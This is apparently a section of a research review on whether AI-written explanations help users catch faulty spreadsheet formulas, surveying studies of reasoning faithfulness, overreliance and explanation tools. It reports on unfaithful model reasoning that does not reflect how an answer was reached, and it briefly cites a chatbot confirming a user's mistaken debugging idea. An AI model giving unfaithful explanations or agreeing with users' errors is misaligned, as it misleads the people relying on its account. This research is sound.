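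Reasoning is faithful if it led to the formula, even if the reasoning is bad. Suppose a model writes, "Over 500 includes 500, so I'll use `>=`", and chooses the sign for that reason. The reasoning is bad but faithful, and the user can see from it what went wrong. Suppose another model writes, "Over 500 excludes 500, so I'll use `>`", but copied the sign from the next column and would have written it anyway. This reasoning is good, but it is unfaithful because it didn't determine the sign. Studies that ask people to rate reasoning usually measure only whether it is good.

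Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, had 21 graduate students judge the reasoning of six models on 100 Python tasks. The students rated whether each step was useful, whether it followed from the earlier ones, and whether the reasoning covered everything in the task. The most common problem was incomplete coverage (44.5% of cases), mainly a failure to consider unusual inputs (32.2%). Reasoning about the discount formula that never mentions blank customer types would have the same flaw. It could still be a faithful account of how the model reached the formula, since the model may not have considered blanks at all.

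The students also didn't see the models' raw reasoning. Xue and colleagues found it too long and hard to interpret, so they asked the models to set out their reasoning in numbered steps. Their example of one category, "claim-implementation mismatch", is a plan to draw vertical lines on a chart that needed horizontal ones. Despite the category's name, this is a mistake about the task and doesn't show that the model departed from its plan, so it isn't evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

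For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts judge the faithfulness of over 1,000 pieces of reasoning from four models. The reasoning covered logic, maths, biology and general factual questions, but not code.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

By these labels, the reasoning was unfaithful for 23% of the correct answers, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning. But the experts saw only the text. They looked for signs such as skipped steps, which made up about a quarter of the signs they recorded. A model can skip a step in an otherwise true account, or write a complete, orderly account that had no effect on its answer. The labels therefore mix faithfulness with quality, and they are open to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that people can't judge faithfulness by looking.

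The researchers also tested whether automatic methods could find the reasoning that the experts had called unfaithful. They scored each method from 0 to 100 with F1, which combines the share of unfaithful cases a method finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Inserting mistakes worked fairly well for Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems, scoring 66.7 against 37.4 for random guessing. For GPT-4o-mini on biology questions, it scored 15.4 against 37.5 for random guessing. Shen and colleagues explain that the test works only if the altered step matters to the answer, which is more often true in a chain of calculations. A formula is closer to the maths problems in this respect, if the tester alters the step that sets the limit.

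Language models that simply read the reasoning and judged it agreed best with the experts overall. But they read the same text as the experts and could respond to the same skipped steps, so the agreement doesn't show that the models could recognise when a well-written sentence about "strictly more than 500" had no effect on the formula.

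## Do explanations help people find wrong formulas?

An explanation can be accurate and faithful and still not help anyone notice that an order of exactly 500 gets a discount. To test whether explanations help, researchers have to show people right and wrong formulas, with and without explanations, and record which ones they accept. The few studies that have done this with spreadsheets were small, so some of the evidence below comes from studies of Python and of SQL, a language for querying databases.

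### What to count

Counting the errors people find isn't enough, because people also find more errors when they simply become more suspicious. Suppose 20 people without an explanation and 20 people with one each judge two formulas, the discount formula and a corrected copy that uses `>`. These results are invented:

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the wrong formula | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
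| Rejected the correct formula | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

With the explanation, 70% of people caught the error, compared with 40% without it. But the explanation also raised the share of people who rejected the correct formula from 10% to 40%. The gap between the two rates was 30 percentage points with or without the explanation, so by this measure it made people warier but no better at telling a wrong formula from a right one.

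*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines "overreliance" as accepting an AI's wrong answer and "underreliance" as rejecting a right one. It describes an earlier experiment with features that push people to think before they accept an answer, such as a delay before the explanation appears. With these features, participants accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. They performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so ratings can't replace counting errors in a study.

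Confidence is worth recording mainly to compare it with correctness, because users who are confident in a wrong formula will copy it down the column, when doubt might have led them to ask a colleague. Time matters too, but a study that measures only how long the work takes to finish can miss later delays. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), an experiment with at most 35 participants, found that developers worked faster with language models but were slower afterwards at tasks that required understanding the code, such as finding bugs.

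### Helper columns in ColDeco

The closest thing to a direct test with spreadsheets is the study of ColDeco, the add-in that splits a calculation into helper columns. Ferdowsi and colleagues gave 24 spreadsheet users four tasks, each with a request the researchers had already written. Participants had to decide whether the resulting column was right. If they thought it was wrong, they also said what request they would try next, which showed whether they had found the real fault.

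Two of the four generated programs were correct. One calculated the total paid after discounts and reimbursements, and the other calculated the length of events in hours. The remaining two programs gave wrong results in a small set of rows. One was supposed to write "Yes" next to a TV show if its popularity was at least 1,000 or it had an average rating of at least 8.0 from at least 10,000 votes. The other was supposed to round book prices so that the last digit became the nearest 4, 5 or 9.

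Each participant did one correct and one faulty task with helper columns, and the other two tasks without them. Everyone had the template descriptions and the summary rows throughout. The time limit was seven minutes per task. On the TV task, the results were:

| | Right | Wrong | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With helper columns | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Without helper columns | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Helper columns didn't improve diagnosis here. Participants did worse with them, though the difference isn't statistically significant. If we count running out of time as a failure, chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 9% of the time. On the book-price task, participants did about equally well in both conditions, with five right answers in one and six in the other, and 10 of the 24 ran out of time.

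Ferdowsi and colleagues think the helper columns took too much work to use in the TV task. The program was a chain of conditions with the fault in the last one, and users had to expand it four times to reach the relevant values. They had little practice and were being timed, so they may have felt overwhelmed. The researchers doubt that the columns misled anyone, partly because participants who had them were also significantly less confident in their answers on this task (p = 0.046). Those participants did worse, so it was appropriate for them to be less confident.

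The ratings were much more positive. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the usefulness of seeing intermediate values 4.5 on average, and one called the feature a "show-your-work button". Summary rows got the highest average, 4.63, but participants tended to rank them last among the three main features, and one said of them, "I still don't know what it means."

The time limit is a weakness of the study, because a third of the attempts at the faulty tasks ended without an answer. Ferdowsi and colleagues suggest that people could diagnose the programs correctly without the limit, but they didn't test that. The choice of programs is also a problem, because both correct programs were simple and both faulty ones were complicated. Participants were right in 43 of 48 attempts when the program was correct and in only 20 of 48 when it was faulty, but we can't tell whether they struggled with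 the complexity or tended to accept what they saw.

Eighteen of the 24 participants were also at least moderately experienced programmers. No group worked without ColDeco, because the researchers thought its features would obviously be better than nothing. The study therefore compares more explanation with less, and can't show whether either is better than none.

### Descriptions that users can edit

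In Liu and colleagues' study of grounded abstraction matching, 12 people used the add-in that turns generated code back into an editable request. Another 12 used a version that helped them phrase their requests according to established guidelines but didn't tell them what the code did.

Everyone in both groups completed all three tasks, so the study couldn't show that descriptions help more people succeed. The group with descriptions took longer on average, about 33 minutes against 28, but the difference wasn't significant, and thinking aloud distorts timing. The groups also didn't differ significantly in number of requests, reported effort or usability ratings. Participants who slightly misread a task, like those who left out the house built in 1970, still counted as successful, so the study provides little evidence about mistakes like the one in row 3.

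The descriptions did change how people worked. In one task, participants had to count how often New Orleans had won the Super Bowl. One participant saw from the description that the code was using the "Host City" column and immediately switched it to "Winner". In another task, the code often checked only one or two of the three conditions a house had to meet. People with descriptions more often recognised this as a partial answer and built on it, while the others tended to discard it. Over the three tasks, participants with descriptions moved on to a next step 19 times, compared with 7 times for those without.

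Differences are larger in studies of SQL. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents STEPS, a tool that splits a generated query into steps and describes each one using fixed rules. If a step is wrong, the user edits its description and the tool rewrites that part of the query. In the study, 24 people used STEPS and two older tools, MISP and DIY. MISP has users answer multiple-choice questions about the query, and DIY has drop-down menus for replacing parts of it. Participants had 10 minutes with each tool for up to eight tasks.

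| Average per participant | MISP | DIY | STEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Tasks finished correctly | 1.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Share of finished tasks that were correct | 57% | 68% | 86% |

Participants accepted a wrong query in 14% of the tasks they finished with STEPS, compared with 32% for DIY and 43% for MISP. People who had never used SQL did about as well as those who wrote it fluently.

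But unlike the other tools, STEPS explains the query, and it also gives users a better way to repair it. Tian and colleagues attribute much of the gain to users being able to correct one step without disturbing the rest. The study can't show how much an explanation would help someone who had to repair the query by other means.

*SQLucid* (2024), by four of the same researchers, adds links between the words in the explanation and the data they refer to, and shows the result of each step, as helper columns do in a spreadsheet. In a study with 30 people, 85% of the tasks they finished with SQLucid were correct, compared with 67% for DIY and 56% for MISP. The two papers' samples may overlap, so we probably shouldn't treat this as independent confirmation. Both papers report that participants finished 3.0 tasks with MISP and 5.4 with DIY, and a participant called P12 makes almost the same comment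 in each.

Participants' confidence followed the same order as their accuracy, averaging 6.42 out of 7 for SQLucid, 5.29 for DIY and 3.79 for MISP. But they gave only one rating per tool, so we can't tell whether they felt less sure about the queries they got wrong.

A smaller experiment with eight people comes closer to isolating the effect of showing intermediate values. Everyone had the written explanation, and the researchers switched the other two features on and off.

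| Version of SQLucid | Tasks finished, out of 8 | Share of those that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation only | 4.9 | 81.6% |
| With links to the data | 5.5 | 83.1% |
| With the result of each step | 5.9 | 83.5% |
| With both | 6.4 | 84.3% |

People worked faster with the extra features, but their accuracy hardly changed. The gain of 2.7 points from the top row to the bottom is less than a fifth of a task per person. Their confidence rose and was highest with both features. The study had only eight participants, so this is weak evidence, but the results resemble those for ColDeco, where people liked seeing the values but didn't diagnose more faults with them.

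### An agent that pauses at each step

A spreadsheet agent can write several formulas, create columns and reorganise data in response to one request, so the user has more to check than a single formula. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built Pista, an Excel agent that pauses whenever it has changed data or formulas, or made a decision that affects later steps. At each pause it shows what it did and why, the formula it used, and the cells the formula reads and fills. The user can ask questions or correct that step. If the correction affects later steps, Pista redoes them in a separate branch and keeps the original, so the user can compare the two.

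Before it starts, Pista also lists decisions that the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values. For the discount request, such a list could include whether an order of exactly 500 qualifies for the discount. The user would then decide this before the formula was written and wouldn't have to spot the error afterward.

Sixteen people did one task with Pista and another with a version of the same agent that lacked these features. That version made all its changes at once and then summarised them. The researchers adapted the tasks from real questions on Excel forums. One task required the agent to calculate prices for orders with several products, and the other required it to weight revenue by probabilities from another sheet. Each task had five requirements.

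After each task, participants explained what the agent had done and why. The researchers counted how often they mentioned a step, the reason for a change, a formula, a place where the agent went wrong, or a specific cell or value. Participants averaged 4.38 such mentions with Pista and 2.94 with the plain agent (p = 0.015). But repeating a wrong description in detail would also raise the count, and Pista had just shown participants descriptions they could repeat.

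The finished work met about the same share of requirements with Pista (0.53) as without it (0.50). Participants identified slightly more problems per session with Pista (2.12 against 1.75), but this count includes problems that Pista pointed out. The researchers also didn't plant any errors, so we don't know how many there were to find in each session.

Sabouri and colleagues argue that taking part in each step leads users to calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the agent's reliability. Their evidence is mostly what participants said. Worryingly, one participant who trusted Pista more "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking, although the agent and its users met only about half the requirements in either condition. Another kept checking by hand and still came to trust Pista more. The researchers did not compare participants' trust with the correctness of each result,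 so they did not show that it was calibrated.

Only 6 of the 16 participants used the display of formulas and cell ranges, where a wrong comparison sign would be visible, while 10 used the written explanations. Most participants were graduate students in their twenties who used language models often, so less experienced users may behave differently.

### Why people skip the check

Researchers have often blamed biases in human thinking for overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people partly choose it, by weighing the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain. They think explanations failed to reduce overreliance in many earlier experiments because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, checking an AI's explanation of its answer to a reading-comprehension question takes roughly as much effort as reading the passage.

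In five experiments, 731 people worked on maze puzzles with answers suggested by a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance, meaning how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. On harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, and they reduced it more when they were easier to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more money for correct ones.

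For a spreadsheet user, a simple version of the trade-off would be to check the formula if:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the user's estimate of the probability that the formula is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, L is what the mistake would cost, and c is the effort of checking, expressed in money. Suppose the shopkeeper thinks there is a 10% chance of a mistake that would cost 200, and that a check would find it 80% of the time. The left side is 0.1 × 0.8 × 200 = 16. If the effort is worth 10, the shopkeeper should check.

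An explanation can change this calculation by making the formula easier to check, as a line like `500>=500` does, because the user can read it at a glance. It can also make the formula seem more trustworthy. If a fluent explanation lowers the shopkeeper's estimate of p from 10% to 5%, the left side falls to 8 and the check no longer seems worth the effort, even though the formula hasn't changed. The maze experiments didn't test this second effect, but it would explain why the Pista user checked less thoroughly. The calculation is also consistent with ColDeco's TV task, where the four expansions made checking laborious.

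On this view, explanations should help most when the formula is hard to read and the explanation is easy to check. A paragraph in the model's own words is easy to check only if the user can compare it with the formula. Users who can't read the formula have to test it on selected rows, so the paragraph may not save them much work. Mazes are a favourable case because anyone can trace a path and see whether it leads out.

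### When the explanation is wrong

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent experiment on flawed explanations. It used Python assertions, which are lines of code that state what should be true of a program's result and raise an error if it isn't. Each of 86 programmers looked at ten short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model, and judged whether the assertion described the function correctly. Half of the assertions were wrong.

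Some assertions had no comment. Others had a comment in plain English that was either exact or flawed in one of three ways. The same categories work for the condition in the discount formula, `AND(B2>=500,C2="Returning")`:

| Type of comment | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact | The customer is returning and the order is 500 or more |
| Stricter than the code | The customer is returning and the order is more than 500 |
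| Looser than the code | The order is 500 or more |
| Stricter in one respect, looser in another | The order is more than 500 |

The programmers rejected only 49% of the wrong assertions, and they also rejected 26% of the correct ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds, so it did not help identify the errors they missed.

Adding comments brought no overall improvement. The odds of a correct judgement with flawed comments were 0.58 times the odds with exact comments. For example, if 65% of people judged correctly with an exact comment, about 52% would do so with a flawed one. Flawed comments also raised confidence, from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25. The accuracy figure compares flawed comments with exact ones, so it doesn't show that flawed comments are worse for accuracy than no comment at all.

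Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten developers to think aloud, and found that they often compared parts of the assertion directly with the documentation. A user who did this with the discount formula would find 500 in both the formula and the request, and might stop checking.

These results cast doubt on the ColDeco researchers' assumption that explanations are obviously better than none, but they may not apply to spreadsheet users. Someone who can't read formulas can gain more from a good explanation than a programmer can, but is also less likely to notice a bad one.

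A model can also mislead people by agreeing with them. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes how 24 novices used chatbots to debug machine-learning code. In one case, the chatbot confirmed a user's mistaken idea. The user thought they were on the right track and spent several more turns on the problem without success. Someone checking a formula runs the same risk when they ask, "This only applies above 500, right?"

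Explanations seem to help more when people can compare alternatives. In the user study for *XSearch* (2026), a tool for finding existing code, participants tried to pick the one piece of code out of five that did what a request asked. Some saw only the code, while others also saw which part of each candidate corresponded to which part of the request. One group that saw these matches reached 85% accuracy, higher than experts who saw only the code. In one example, the candidates differed in whether they overwrote existing entries, which is easy to miss when looking at a single piece of code.

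But the participants' task always included a correct answer, so they only had to find it. A user with a single formula has to consider that it may be wrong.

### A small study with planted errors

Kaufman and colleagues' design would also work for spreadsheet formulas. A small version could use 24 spreadsheet users and six formulas, each with a correct version and a faulty one that differs in a single place, such as a wrong comparison sign, a missing condition or the wrong column. This avoids the problem in the ColDeco study, because the correct and faulty formulas are equally complicated.

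Each version appears with an accurate explanation, an inaccurate explanation or none, which makes six conditions. Every participant sees all six formulas once, each in a different condition. The researchers prepare six arrangements and randomly assign four people to each, so that every formula appears equally often in every condition. The order of the formulas is also random.

For the discount formula, the request should say "more than 500" instead of "over 500", so that nobody can accept the faulty version because they read "over" differently. The explanations would then describe the threshold like this:

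| Formula | Accurate explanation | Inaccurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| `>=500` (wrong) | "500 or more" | "more than 500" |
| `>500` (correct) | "more than 500" | "500 or more" |

A participant who only compares the explanation with the request will be right when the explanation is accurate and wrong when it is inaccurate. A participant who runs the formula on an order of 500 will be right in all four cases. The difference in participants' accuracy between the two columns therefore shows how much they rely on the explanation without checking it.

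Participants should work in an ordinary spreadsheet where they can change values and add columns, with enough time that few run out. For each formula, the researchers record whether the participant accepts it and how long the decision takes. Anyone who rejects a formula also has to identify a row where the result is wrong and give the correct result. Otherwise, someone who rejects a faulty formula for a mistaken reason would get credit for finding the error.

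Participants also state how likely they are to be right, and the researchers score this figure with:

(c − y)²

Here c is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the judgement is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% sure and wrong scores 0.81, while someone who is 60% sure and wrong scores 0.36. At the end, the researchers ask people which explanations they liked, and report those answers separately.

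With 24 participants, each condition gets 24 judgements. Suppose people catch 70% of the errors with accurate explanations and 30% with inaccurate ones. A study of this size would detect that difference about 85% of the time, if we treat the judgements as independent. Detecting a smaller effect, such as an increase from 50% without an explanation to 65% with an accurate one, would take about 170 judgements per condition. So the small study could show that inaccurate explanations mislead many people, but would probably miss a modest benefit from accurate ones.

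Half of the formulas and half of the explanations in this study are wrong. Participants who notice this may become more careful than they would be at work, and the study would then underestimate how often explanations mislead people. The researchers can reduce this effect by starting with three correct formulas that have accurate explanations and leaving those three out of the analysis. Each person would then see nine formulas. In the pilot study by Kaufman and colleagues, participants began to lose attention after ten.
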